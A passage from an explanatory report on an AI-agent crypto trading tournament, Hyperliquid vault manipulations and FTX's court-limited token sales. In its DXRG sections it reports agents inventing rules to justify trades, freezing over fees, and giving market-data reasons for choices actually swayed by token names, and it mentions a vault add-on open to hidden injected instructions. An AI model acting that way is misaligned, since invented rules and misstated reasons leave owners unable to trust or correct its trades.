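| Allowed tokens | The tournament's own | A program outside the model |
| Withdrawals by the agent | None | The vault's contract |

An agent could still lose a lot of money within the hard limits. Even at the strictest setting, which capped each trade at 5 per cent of available ether, an agent could spend half its ether in 14 purchases, or 70 minutes if it bought every five minutes. The study mentions position limits without giving their size, and it describes no daily cap. The prompt included an instruction to wait about 20 minutes before buying more of the same token, but an agent could buy the other eleven in the meantime.

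The ban on withdrawals was much stronger because DXRG's trading software held a key that could only submit swaps. The software couldn't send ether to a stranger, raise the vault's limits or change its owner. A transfer like Lobstar Wilde's would have failed regardless of the model's output.

Owners could still withdraw money, though DXRG (2026) confusingly told them both that they could do so at any time and that they could not "manually access" their vaults. According to Barton and colleagues, owners could withdraw ether that the agent had not spent, pause the agent or order an emergency sale. An owner whose money was in POOPCOIN had to sell it first, at the pool's price at the time.

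An owner could also undo the protection by giving their own key to another agent. *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), a security audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub, rated an add-on for managing vaults as high-risk. The add-on needed the owner's private key, could withdraw ether, and read outside data that might contain hidden instructions. An agent tricked the way Grok and Bankr were could use the key to empty the vault.

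Users could also influence individual trades, despite DXRG's slogan of "no human trading". The prompt instructed agents to carry out high-priority commands such as "buy now" whenever they could, so a user could place an order in words and wait about five minutes for the agent to act. Strategies were also public. A user who saw that 200 vaults would sell a token after a 20 per cent fall could tell their own agent to sell first. The rules allowed at least this kind of trading ahead of others, although Barton claimed in the press release that nobody could manipulate the market.

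### What the 99.9 per cent leaves out

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of valid transactions settled, meaning that the blockchain completed the trade. They count only proposals that the software could read, check and submit, and that passed the checks, so garbled answers and attempts to spend more than the vault contains don't lower the rate. If agents proposed 1,000 trades, the checks rejected 100, and 899 of the other 900 settled, the settlement rate would be 99.9 per cent even though one proposal in ten was faulty. The study gives no rejection rate for the live trial.

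Bad trades also count as successes in the settlement rate. An agent that misunderstood its instructions and sold everything at the day's lowest price would raise the rate if the sale went through.

The study's second figure of 99.9 per cent comes from an internal test in which models had to construct a correct swap on Ethereum. Anthropic's Claude 4 succeeded 87 per cent of the time and Claude 4.6 96 per cent. DXRG's prompt changes and checks then raised the rate to 99.9 per cent. This supports the study's claim that much of an agent's reliability comes from the software around the model, but the test didn't measure whether a trade was worth making.

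### Rehearsals

DXRG first ran a market with play money, the DX Terminal simulation of May 2025. Bankless' *The Biggest Financial Simulation in Crypto?* describes it as a week-long contest. Its 36,651 agents made 2.07 million trades and created 5,777 tokens, most of which attracted few traders, much as on Pump.fun. The agents also tended to rush into the same tokens, so the builders had seen herding nine months before real money was at risk.

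Before the real market opened, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They collected 3,000 trading situations, each with prices, holdings and strategies, and replayed them with different versions of the prompt. Since the situations stayed the same, a consistent change in behaviour probably came from the new wording. The team also ran about 2,000 agents together over many turns, because some faults appeared only after an agent had read its own earlier decisions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by stated motive.

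The team left the model, the prompt and the checks unchanged for all 21 days of the live trial. Keeping them fixed prevents the kind of accident Bankr had when it rewrote its agent and lost a safety restriction. It also means that the trial's record comes from one known version of the software.

The software launched in stages, but individual agents did not have to earn their authority. A vault could start with the loosest limits available. The prompt describes one cap that rose in steps, which applied to newly launched tokens. It started at 0.01 ETH per purchase and rose by 0.01 ETH every five minutes, until it was removed after 50 minutes. The increases depended on the token's age, so agents that had traded badly got them too.

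### Invented rules and fear of fees

In early tests, agents justified 57 per cent of their sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". An agent could invent a rule, later see it in its record of past decisions and treat it as policy, paying a fee each time it followed the rule. The team removed wording that sounded like law, told agents that past decisions were not precedents and forbade them to invent thresholds. The share then fell to 3 per cent in testing.

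Some agents stopped trading because of the fee. The team had moved one sentence about the 2.3 per cent cost from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, which raised the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees from 3 to 74 per cent. At one stage, fees were the main reason for 32.5 per cent of decisions to do nothing. The team then put the cost beside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10 to 50 per cent, and the share fell below 10 per cent.

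Barton and colleagues call this behaviour "fee paralysis", but the agents may have been right to be cautious. A price that moves 30 per cent in a day can rise or fall, and in a market closed to outsiders the agents can't all sell at a profit, though they all pay the fee. A company that charges 2 per cent per swap also has a commercial reason to prefer agents that trade. The tests showed that the new wording made agents more willing to spend, but not that it made their users better off.

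The agents also misread numbers in their instructions. To slow the agents down, the team gave each level of the Trading Activity slider a minimum share of turns on which the agent should do nothing. The team meant these figures as rough guidance, but the agents treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, meant to be the most active, traded on 8.3 per cent of turns, compared with 10.7 per cent at level 3 and 12.9 per cent at level 4. Agents also read permission to put "up to 33%" in a token as an instruction to hold equal thirds, and some paid fees to keep the thirds equal.

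Removing the minimums fixed the activity slider. In the live trial, agents at the lowest setting traded on 2.8 per cent of turns and those at the highest on 16.8 per cent. Some agents in testing had also begun to cite the number of turns since their last trade as a reason to trade. The team told the agents that the five-minute interval was only a feature of the software and had no meaning for the market.

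The order of instructions mattered even when a user had given one of them priority. In the original prompt, general advice on pacing came before the exceptions for high-priority strategies. In 68.6 per cent of the cases where agents did nothing, the pacing advice was still blocking the strategy, so the team had to put the exceptions first.

### A crash that came with a payout

The mistake that looked most expensive in testing involved DOGPANTS, a token the system was about to eliminate. Under the rules, the system would use the money in the DOGPANTS pool to buy the leading token and compensate DOGPANTS holders from a reserve in proportion to their holdings. The price of DOGPANTS crashed, but holders could still get more by waiting than by selling. For example, someone whose tokens would sell for $20 in the pool might instead receive $50 of the leading token.

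The agents' prompts described the crash first, and the agents took it as a sign that the investment had failed. They submitted 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The team then rewrote that part of the prompt to begin with the payout, using the wording of the official rules. In the affected test group, the share of capital invested in tokens later rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent.

Barton and colleagues say they gave the agents only the facts and left the decision to them. But their fee test had shown how strongly these agents respond to whatever comes first, so putting the payout first also pushed them towards holding. A test with the same facts in a random order would have shown how much of the change came from better information.

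DXRG had an easier job here than most operators because it ran all twelve tokens under one set of rules. An agent holding 300 donated tokens may have to handle a different transfer tax, replacement offer or redemption date for each. For example, when ai16z replaced its token at six for one, an agent that saw only the old token's price chart would have missed the offer. Someone has to find these rules and put them in the prompt, and a token's creator can write misleading ones.

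### Half the market in an hour

On the third day of live trading, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought FEET within one hour. Over the whole trial, agents averaged about 600 on-chain actions an hour across all tokens, so that hour's FEET purchases alone were more than double the average.

The agents couldn't message each other, but they read the same market data. Each purchase of FEET raised the volume and price that later agents saw, which made the token look more attractive. People also chase rising prices, and Barton and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, but they think the shared model and prompt probably made the rush worse. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) studies this mechanism in a simulated market, where trading agents that interpret the market's state in similar ways can make it unstable.

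The study also counts 3,878 sell cascades, defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. The largest involved 438 sales of POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them.

That total is weaker evidence of herding than the rush into FEET. Ten vaults are 0.3 per cent of those active, and as tokens disappeared, agents had fewer left to sell. If half of the 300,000 on-chain actions were sales, and agents spread them evenly, each of twelve tokens would have about four sales every ten minutes, and ten would be rare. With five tokens left, the average would be ten, and agents acting independently would reach ten about half the time. Measuring herding would require comparing the count with the number expected by chance at each stage of the tournament.

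The study also reports that 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token in question. It attributes this variety to users' different settings and holdings. The figure can't show that buying and selling were balanced, however, because a period counts even if only one agent buys while 400 sell.

### Small sales, large falls

A limit on each vault restricts one owner's trade, but a pool's price responds to the total. DXRG's prompt gave each agent a maximum price impact, and a program could enforce such a maximum perfectly while hundreds of agents drove the price down together. Each sale starts from the price that the last one left. If nobody buys in between, the price falls as follows:

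| Price impact of each sale | After 10 sales | After 100 sales | After 438 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 89% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

The last column uses the number of sales in the POOPCOIN cascade, but it doesn't estimate what happened to that token, because the study doesn't report the price and some agents may have been buying at the time. Slippage limits help little, because each agent gets a fresh quote that already reflects the earlier sales.

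Purchases by many vaults also add up, even when each vault stays within its limits. At the trial's average of $67, the 1,544 vaults that bought FEET would have spent about $103,000. In a constant-product pool that started with $100,000, that would slightly more than quadruple the price, so the last buyers would pay about four times as much as the first. Even the starting cap of 0.01 ETH on new tokens would let 3,454 vaults put nearly 35 ETH into one token on their first turn.

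DXRG could have set a combined limit for all vaults, for instance by capping net sales of each token over ten minutes, because its own software submitted every vault's trades. But it would then have had to decide who gets to sell. With a queue, the owners at the back bear the loss, even if they had told their agents to sell at the first sign of trouble. Filling all the orders from a ten-minute period at the same price would treat owners more evenly, but each would complete only part of their sale, and the pool would still have limited money to pay them.

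When agents belong to different companies, no single program receives all the orders, so the pool would have to enforce any combined limit. Restricting sales gives holders another reason to sell early, and buyers may avoid a token they can't freely sell.

### Animal names

DXRG also ran a test called MEMEbench to see whether token names influence models' choices. The company reconstructed situations from live trading and rotated the tokens' names while keeping the market statistics the same. If a model picks a token more often under a new name, the name must have influenced the choice. The test covered 383 names and 18,560 model calls. Models picked tokens with animal names more often than others, and Barton and colleagues report similar patterns in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen.

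They don't give the size of the preference, so it may be too small to matter beside a large price move. Still, a token's creator can choose any name for free, and can test names on the same models first. A shared preference would also lead many agents to buy the same token at once. The preference doesn't easily explain the rush into FEET, which isn't an animal.

The models often explained choices that the name had influenced by citing market data. An operator who checks an agent's trades by reading its reasoning would miss this bias. The mismatch also casts some doubt on the earlier results for invented rules and fees, which came from classifying what agents wrote. Agents told not to cite invented rules may, to some extent, have kept acting on them without citing them. The changes in how often agents traded are better evidence because they don't depend on the agents' explanations.

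### Who made money

Barton and colleagues give no overall profit or loss for the 3,505 vaults, and DXRG issued its press releases before the trial ended. The researchers refer readers to a public dashboard of the transactions, and someone could calculate a total from the ledger.

Fees of 2.3 per cent on $20 million of trading come to about $460,000, or 7.5 per cent of the $6.1 million that users had deposited by 26 February. The fees were a smaller share of all deposits, because more users joined later. Users may also have got some of the money back if the fees helped to fund the reserve for eliminated tokens.

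The agents could not all turn their gains into ether, because there were no outside buyers until the surviving token opened to the public. The study counts a vault as profitable if its final value was above the amount its owner had deployed, after fees, but doesn't specify whether that value is based on quoted prices or on what the vault's holdings could actually have been sold for. The difference could be large if the surviving token's pool held only a small share of its supply.

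A token payout after the study's final valuation could have turned some losses into profits, which makes the result harder to judge. According to MEXC, users could claim up to 75 million tokens after the trial, with 80 per cent of the weighting based on how much their vaults had traded. This favoured the users who had paid the most in fees.

Among the active groups, the one with the highest share of owners finishing in profit was the 87 who never chatted with their agents but actively used the sliders and strategy page. Only 41 per cent of them made a profit, so if the groups together covered all the active owners, most active owners did not. The percentage does not reflect the size of gains or losses, so even this group could have lost money overall if its losers lost more than its winners gained.

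With only 87 owners, chance alone could have moved the rate by about ten percentage points either way. The authors also singled out this group as the best of several small ones, and a group chosen that way tends to look better than it is.

Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to "outperform" or pick winners. The study doesn't give the two rates behind this ratio, which could be 42 per cent and 10 per cent, or 8.4 per cent and 2 per cent. People who write exit conditions may also have more trading experience, choose different tokens or watch their vaults more closely. Vaults with mostly Chinese instructions did better than those with mostly English ones. Qwen may perform better with Chinese instructions, but the two groups also differed in activity and in how specific their strategies were. To find out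 whether exit conditions help, DXRG would have to assign them at random to vaults with similar settings and compare what the owners could withdraw.

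## Hyperliquid: an automated vault and a manipulated token

On 26 March 2025, a group of accounts on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid left an automated vault with a paper loss of at least $12 million in a memecoin called JELLY. The vault, HLP, followed programmed rules and was not a language-model agent, so nobody could talk it into a bad payment as the thief did with Bankr's agent. Instead, the attackers used those rules to make the vault take over a large position in JELLY, a thinly traded token whose price then rose.

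Hyperliquid's *Protocol vaults* describes HLP as a pool of customer deposits that quotes prices to traders, takes part in liquidations and earns a share of trading fees. Depositors share its profits and losses. It held roughly $290 million on the day of the attack, according to *2025-26-03_Incident*, an unofficial timeline built from on-chain records.

### Positions the vault has to accept

Hyperliquid's customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price with no end date. Regular "funding" payments between traders keep the contract's price close to the asset's, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains. A trader with a long position gains when the price rises, and one with a short position gains when it falls. Neither has to own the asset, but each puts up margin, a deposit that covers only part of the position's value.

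Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* describes what happens when a trader's margin runs low. For its riskiest assets, the exchange limits positions to three times the margin. Suppose a trader puts up $3,000 and shorts $9,000 of such a token. If the price rises by about 14 per cent, the remaining margin falls below the required minimum, and the exchange tries to liquidate the position, which means closing it by buying contracts from other traders. If too few people are selling and the price reaches 20 per cent above its starting point, HLP takes over the short along with the last $1,200 of margin.

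HLP makes money if it can then close the short at a price less than 11 per cent higher. But if the price quadruples from its starting point, the short loses $27,000. The trader's margin covers $3,000 of that, and HLP pays the other $24,000.

The exchange has one more defence, auto-deleveraging. When a losing account's value falls below zero, it closes the positions of traders on the winning side. According to Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, the exchange ranks those traders by profit and leverage.

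### From a short to a $12 million loss

JELLY was launched on Pump.fun, and its tokens were worth about $10 million in total, according to OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025). The research firm Four Pillars puts JELLY trading outside Hyperliquid at under $500,000 a day.

At 12:53 UTC one account shorted 430 million JELLY at about $0.0095, while two others took long positions totalling 427 million. Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) values the short at $4.1 million and the longs at $2.15 million and $1.9 million. OAK Research puts the short at $4.5 million and each long at about $2.5 million. Pump.fun tokens usually have a supply of 1 billion, and the short alone equalled 43 per cent of that. Because the positions nearly cancelled out, the group had little to lose from a price move in either direction.

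Ten minutes later, the short account closed a small part of its position and withdrew all the margin it could. The exchange liquidated the rest within a minute, and HLP took over a short of 398 million JELLY at $0.011282. According to OAK Research and the timeline, the withdrawal caused the liquidation, while Arkham attributes it to the rising price. Both may have contributed, since the price had already risen 19 per cent between the attackers' entry and the vault's.

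Heavy buying then drove JELLY up to $0.05, according to the timeline. Hyperliquid based its price partly on prices at outside exchanges, and several of the largest didn't list the token, so a few markets had a lot of influence. The timeline's author thinks the attackers concentrated on the exchange Bybit, but OAK Research points to a Solana wallet that bought JELLY on the open market. Other traders joined in, expecting the price to keep rising.

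The vault's paper loss peaked at about $12 million according to OAK Research and $13.5 million according to CoinDesk. For a short of 398 million tokens, those losses imply token prices of 4.1 and 4.5 cents. CoinDesk also reports an outside price of $0.50, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, because the loss at that price would have been about $195 million.

Auto-deleveraging did not start. According to OAK Research, HLP's liquidation component could draw on the whole vault's money, so the exchange compared the loss with about $290 million and found it small. Meanwhile, Four Pillars reports that HLP was closing the position in equal portions on a schedule, whether or not the market could absorb them.

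At about 15:00 UTC, Hyperliquid's team proposed delisting JELLY. The exchange's validators, who run the computers that maintain its blockchain, approved this within two minutes, and at 15:15 the exchange closed every JELLY position at $0.0095. The vault's paper loss became a profit of about $700,000. This matches the on-chain figures, since a short of 398 million tokens opened at $0.011282 and closed at $0.0095 earns about $710,000.

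Hyperliquid said its foundation would compensate all users except "flagged addresses", according to a statement quoted by CoinDesk. Arkham found that the attackers had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn $6.26 million, with $900,000 still in the two long accounts. They roughly broke even on the exchange if they recovered that money, and lost about $900,000 if they didn't. These estimates exclude any gains or losses on JELLY elsewhere.

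### When the attack pays

The economics are easier to see in a small market, such as the earlier constant-product pool with 10 million tokens and $100,000. An attacker opens a $90,000 short with $30,000 of margin and an equal long from a second account. The attacker then buys tokens from the pool to raise the price, and HLP, or a similar vault, takes over the short.

Multiplying the price by k takes y(√k − 1) dollars, where y is the number of dollars in the pool. The long gains what the short loses, but the attacker pays only the first $30,000 of the short's loss. The attacker's profit on the exchange therefore equals the vault's loss. The last column repeats the calculation for a short a third as large, with $10,000 of margin:

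| Price multiplied by | Dollars spent in the pool | Vault's loss on a $90,000 short | Vault's loss on a $30,000 short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | $10,000 | None | None |
| 2.25 | $50,000 | $82,500 | $27,500 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| 9 | $200,000 | $690,000 | $230,000 |

The attack on the larger short would be profitable once the price had risen by about 65 per cent, even if the tokens bought from the pool became worthless. An attack on the smaller short would require a much bigger purchase to be profitable. In practice, the attacker can usually resell some of the tokens. If nobody else traded, quadrupling the price and selling everything back would cost only about $600 in fees, which would make even the smaller short worth attacking.

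This example assumes that the exchange takes its price from the pool and that the attacker can close the long at the high price. The vault may buy the attacker's contracts itself, because it has to buy contracts to close its short. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) models how a forced order like this moves the price against the exchange. The average price worsens in proportion to the size of the order, so doubling the position more than doubles the loss.

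The JELLY attackers needed more money than this because they had to move several markets. *2025-26-03*, a later version of the timeline, includes a report that one holder had 124.6 million JELLY, worth $4.85 million. Even if this holder was an attacker and paid that much for the tokens, the cost would have been less than half of the vault's paper loss.

Traders also do this kind of buying in pools that hold little money when there is no vault to exploit. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found 72 cases, involving 40 memecoins, in which someone inflated a price by trading against such a pool. The median case came 209 days after the token's creation, so a token's age is poor evidence that its price is safe to use.

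Even a heavily traded asset can have a market too thin for the bets that depend on it. In October 2026, a new exchange called Papertrade let traders bet up to 1,000 times their margin on ether, using Hyperliquid's price. At that leverage, a price move of 0.1 per cent is worth as much as the entire margin. The Block's *Trader nets $1.28 million on new 1,000x exchange Papertrade* (2026) reports that one trader opened positions there, moved the price by trading ether on Hyperliquid, and took $1.28 million from Papertrade's automated pool. The trader paid about $52,000 in fees on Hyperliquid and may also have lost money there by buying high and selling low. Papertrade later said the trader had returned nearly all the gains through new accounts, but The Block could not verify this.

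### New limits, then POPCAT

HLP had lost money on an oversized liquidation before. Two weeks before the JELLY attack, a large position in ether left it with a loss of about $4 million, according to The Block's *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* (2025). After JELLY, Hyperliquid announced several changes, which OAK Research and The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* describe:

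- The part of HLP that takes over failed positions could use only a small percentage of the vault's money.
- Auto-deleveraging would start when that part's own losses passed a threshold.
- The cap on all open positions in a token would depend on the token's market value and on how much traders were offering to buy and sell.
- Validators could vote on the blockchain to delist a token.

On 12 November 2025, someone attacked the vault again through another memecoin, POPCAT. *How Hyperliquid's HLP Vault Turns Market Chaos Into Profit* (Loke, 2026) reports that the attacker spread $3 million across 19 wallets and built a long position of $26 million to $30 million. An order to buy about $20 million of POPCAT at $0.21 made demand look strong. When the attacker cancelled it, the price collapsed and the exchange liquidated the long position. The Defiant's *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million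 Loss for Hyperliquid Vault* reports that HLP took over more than $25 million of the position and lost $4.9 million.

The new cap had therefore allowed a position about seven times as large as the JELLY short. Using many wallets shouldn't have gotten around the cap, because it applied to all positions in a token together. If a cap rises with the displayed orders, a trader can also place a large order to raise it and cancel the order later. The reports don't establish whether POPCAT's cap rose for this reason.

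People intervened again. This time, Hyperliquid's staff stopped HLP deposits and withdrawals and closed the position by hand, but nobody rewrote the price. A separate automatic safeguard locked the bridge, the program that moves money to and from the exchange, for about 25 minutes.

The attacker lost the $3 million of margin, so they profited only if their other trades earned more than that. Together, the attacker and the vault lost $7.9 million, mostly to traders on the other side, some of whom may have been the attacker using other accounts. MLMabc, an on-chain analyst quoted by ForkLog, thought the aim was to harm Hyperliquid, in which case the attacker may have been willing to take the loss.

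In April 2026 the vault lost less in an attack that used Fartcoin, the memecoin that Truth Terminal had once held. Four wallets built a $15 million long and let the exchange liquidate it. Auto-deleveraging started, but HLP lost about $1.5 million, according to CryptoPotato's *Fartcoin Manipulation Attempt Backfires with $3M Liquidation*. The attacker lost about $3 million on paper, though the security firm PeckShield thought hedges elsewhere had probably more than covered the loss. The vault lost 50 cents for each dollar the attacker lost on the exchange, compared with $1.63 in the POPCAT attack. The new trigger for auto-deleveraging may explain the improvement, but comparing two attacks of different sizes can't prove it.

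HLP could afford all these losses. Loke calculates that it had made $136.9 million in total by June 2026, much of it by taking over failed positions during market crashes. But its deposits had fallen from $603.9 million to $268.6 million in nine months, and Loke thinks the repeated attacks were part of the reason.

An agent that accepts any token sent to it has a similar weakness, because strangers choose what it holds. HLP's exposure was worse in one respect, because the loss on a short keeps growing as the price rises, while the most an agent can lose on a donated token is the token's value.

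### A price chosen by vote

Supporters of the JELLY settlement argue that it protected depositors from a deliberate attack. Closing the positions at the market price would have paid the attackers' gains out of the vault. Those gains reached $8.2 million on paper at one point, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze delists token* (2025). OAK Research adds that ordinary traders with long positions received refunds at the pre-delisting price, and that a small group of validators could act before the loss grew.

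The vault was further from losing everything than some users feared. FXStreet reports speculation that HLP would be wiped out if JELLY's market value reached $150 million. With 1 billion tokens, that would mean a price of $0.15 and a loss of about $55 million, or a fifth of the vault. The vault would have lost all $290 million only if JELLY had reached about $0.74. Depositors might have withdrawn their money long before then, but the validators acted when the vault was down less than 5 per cent.

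Critics objected that the people who changed the price had an interest in the result. Blockworks reports that five validators belonging to Hyperliquid's foundation held more than half of the voting stake, and calls the settlement a discretionary decision to save the exchange's capital. Gracy Chen, who runs the rival exchange Bitget, called the settlement "immature, unethical and unprofessional". She had a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, but Hyperliquid still had a conflict of interest.

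The choice of price supports the critics. The vault made a profit at the chosen price of $0.0095, whereas it would have broken even at $0.011282. The chosen price was also a doubtful measure of JELLY's value before the attack, because the token had just fallen by about 30 per cent and, according to the timeline, the attackers caused that fall.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compare emergency powers by how much they affect and who can use them. A small group has more discretion and its decisions are harder to defend than a wide vote, but it can act quickly when a vote might come too late. Across 705 incidents, they found that narrow interventions contained the damage at least as well as broad ones. The JELLY settlement was narrow because it affected a single market. It was formally a vote, but the foundation's stake made it closer to a decision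 by a small group.

Hyperliquid soon tested a system in which a delisting takes effect automatically once validators with enough stake have voted for it. AMBCrypto reports that four of the foundation's validators ran the test on 29 March 2025 with the token MYRO. The system made the votes public but left most of the stake with the foundation. The exchange could also leave less to discretion by publishing in advance the loss that triggers an emergency settlement and a formula for the settlement price, such as an average over the previous week.

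Four Pillars argues that an attacker who forces people to step in has already succeeded, because the intervention undermines the exchange's claim to run on code. It proposes setting a separate loss limit for each market and closing positions only as fast as buyers and sellers can absorb them. Such limits would matter even more to an operator whose agent buys thinly traded tokens from ordinary pools. Hyperliquid could settle JELLY at an earlier price because it controlled the contracts, but an agent's operator can't reverse a confirmed purchase.

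## The FTX estate: selling illiquid tokens under weekly limits

FTX, a crypto exchange, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. A court set limits for its managers before they began selling its tokens, whereas Hyperliquid tightened its vault's limits only after attackers had used a thinly traded token against it. The managers had to turn FTX's remaining assets, known as the estate, into money for customers and other creditors. They were people, not AI agents, but they received staged authority over a portfolio like ai16z's but far larger. It held more than 1,300 kinds of token, most of them hard to sell.

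### Busy markets and captive ones

On 31 August 2023 the estate's main crypto holdings had a quoted value of $3.4 billion. *How much debt can FTX, which holds $3.4 billion in crypto assets* (Cat Brother and Wu, 2023) lists the ten largest from a court filing. Together these ten made up 72 per cent of the total, and the three largest were $1.16 billion of SOL, $560 million of bitcoin and $192 million of ether. The SOL was about 16 per cent of that token's supply, according to CoinDesk.

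CryptoSlate's *FTX court filing reveals $7B in assets* reports that the same filing covered over 1,300 lesser-known assets that did not meet the estate's liquidity thresholds. Newsio lists the three largest as SRM at $362 million, MAPS at $309 million and OXY at $164 million. Any of these would have made the top ten, so the $3.4 billion figure must exclude them.

A thin market was a problem only where the estate held a lot of the token. Analysis Group's *Digital Asset Valuation* compares four cases. FTX held a modest amount of bitcoin, which traded heavily, so selling it would barely have moved the price. SOL also traded heavily, but the estate held so much that a discount was possible. The estate held huge amounts of MAPS and OXY, which had few buyers. HERO also had few buyers, but FTX held so little that the market could have absorbed the sale. Sabrina Howell, a finance professor who testified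 for the estate, studied 1,321 assets and found that an orderly sale would have cost more than 10 per cent of the market price for only 71 of them.

The estate held over 99 per cent of all MAPS, over 97 per cent of OXY and over 95 per cent of SRM. If a seller holds 99 per cent of a token and the simple pool described earlier holds the other 1 per cent, selling the whole holding into the pool recovers 1 per cent of its quoted value. For MAPS that would be about $3 million instead of $309 million. These tokens also traded on exchanges that work differently, but there too the price came from trades in a small fraction of the supply.

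FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, explained in a 2022 interview how such prices can make someone look rich. The creator of a worthless token releases a tiny part of the supply and waits for someone to pay something for it. The creator then values the unreleased tokens at that price and borrows dollars against them. If 30 million of 1 billion tokens trade at $1, the other 970 million appear to be worth $970 million. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recounts the interview and notes that MAPS, OXY and SRM had made up 53 per cent of the face value of FTX's assets.

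### A positive price and no value

Three groups of creditors thought their claims to these tokens were worth more than $800 million. On 26 June 2024 Judge John Dorsey ruled on the discounts in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the first such valuation of claims to crypto tokens he could find:

| Token | Estate's share of supply | Discount proposed by a creditors' expert | Discount the judge adopted |
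|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | Over 99% | 43–45% | 100% |
| OXY | Over 97% | 35–36% | 99.9% |
| SRM | Over 95% | 45–46% | 18.6% |

Both sides accepted that a large holder has to sell gradually. The creditors' expert, Fotios Konstantinidis, assumed sales of up to 10 per cent of a token's daily trading volume. That limit adjusts to each market, unlike ai16z's fixed $500. But he counted only his clients' tokens and assumed that trading in MAPS and OXY would grow by more than 850 per cent in a year. He based that growth on 20 "peer" tokens, two of which were pegged to the price of gold. Howell reran his method with the estate's tokens included and no growth in volume, and found that an orderly sale would take between 5 and 211 years.

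Howell's first model estimated the cost of trading a large position, and for some assets the estimate was more than 10,000 per cent of the price. She cut those results to 100 per cent, and the judge took the need for that correction as a sign that the model was the wrong tool.

The low discount for SRM shows how much a valuation can depend on one input, in this case the starting volume. Howell's rebuttal report had put the discount at 76 per cent, or 99 per cent with a further adjustment for the estate's own selling. Judge Dorsey thought she had set the starting volume too low by excluding certain exchanges, so he used only her scenarios with Konstantinidis's volumes. At discounts of 18.6, 76 and 99 per cent, the $362 million of SRM in the filing would be worth about $295 million, $87 million and $4 million. An agent that takes its volume figures from the wrong exchanges could make an equally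 large error.

Two of the creditor groups appealed, arguing that a token with a positive price can't be worth nothing, because the first few sold must bring in something. Judge Thomas Ambro of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware upheld the ruling on 3 December 2025. He reasoned that informed buyers would know the seller had to accept any price and would bid close to zero. The creditors were probably right that someone would have bought a handful of MAPS, but the law required only a rough estimate.

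### Fifty million dollars, then a hundred

Judge Dorsey had approved the plan for selling the tokens on 13 September 2023. According to CryptoSlate's *Bankruptcy court grants FTX permission to liquidate certain crypto assets*, the managers were "authorized, but not directed" to sell, and had to sell through an investment adviser unless the court ordered otherwise. The most detailed summary of the limits is one that Binance, another exchange, published from screenshots of the order. Weeks ran from Saturday to Friday, and the stages were:

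| Weekly limit | When it applied | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | First period | Nobody beyond the court's order |
| $100 million | Each later week | Nobody beyond the court's order |
| A temporary increase | One week at a time | Two creditor committees in writing, with notice to the US Trustee |
| $200 million | Permanently | The court, in a new order |

The US Trustee is the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases. Published accounts agree on the three dollar amounts but not on how the managers reached the second, $100 million. Blockworks' *FTX can begin selling its digital assets, bankruptcy court rules* also describes a plan to sell $100 million a week. CryptoSlate and Protos' *FTX gets approval to liquidate its crypto* report that the managers needed further approval to go from $50 million to $100 million. Binance's version is more likely to be right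 because it follows the order's wording clause by clause, though its summary of the temporary increase is garbled and gives no clear maximum.

The limit applied to all tokens combined, so total permitted sales didn't grow with the number of tokens, as they may have under ai16z's limit. At $100 million a week, the managers would have needed about eight months to sell the $3.4 billion. Because the cap was sized for such a large portfolio, it did little to protect the most thinly traded tokens. For example, the managers could have offered all their MAPS in one week without reaching it.

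The cap also counted the cash received rather than the quoted value of the tokens sold, so a lower sale price allowed the manager to sell more tokens. $100 million of proceeds covers 581,000 SOL at $172 a token, but nearly 1.6 million at $64. Tokens given away would not have counted toward the limit at all. An operator who wants to bound losses should value the tokens leaving the account at a pre-sale price, count that value toward the cap, and limit the discount separately.

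The managers also had to notify the committees and the US Trustee before selling bitcoin, ether or tokens connected with FTX insiders. Blockworks reports a notice period of at least ten days, while CryptoSlate reports ten business days. Blockworks includes FTX's own token, FTT, under the notice rule, but CryptoSlate reports that selling it required another court order. The original order banned sales to insiders and required regular reports on transactions and holdings.

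The managers could hedge bitcoin and ether by taking positions that would gain if prices fell. If they sold futures on the estate's $560 million of bitcoin and the price then dropped by 20 per cent, the coins would lose $112 million and the futures would gain about as much. Hedging removed much of the risk of selling slowly, but the managers could not hedge SOL, the largest holding. Hedges needed prior approval but did not count towards the weekly limit, so the limit did not cap everything the managers could lose. A hedge in the wrong direction, or one far larger than the holding, could have cost the estate more than a week of bad sales.

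Two customers objected at the hearing that the sales could crash crypto prices and that FTX might not own all the coins. Huang and Pettigrove report that the judge dismissed both concerns. The committees supported the plan despite some reservations. FTX's lawyers said the assets sat in a single pool that nobody could trace to individual customers.

### Locked SOL at $64

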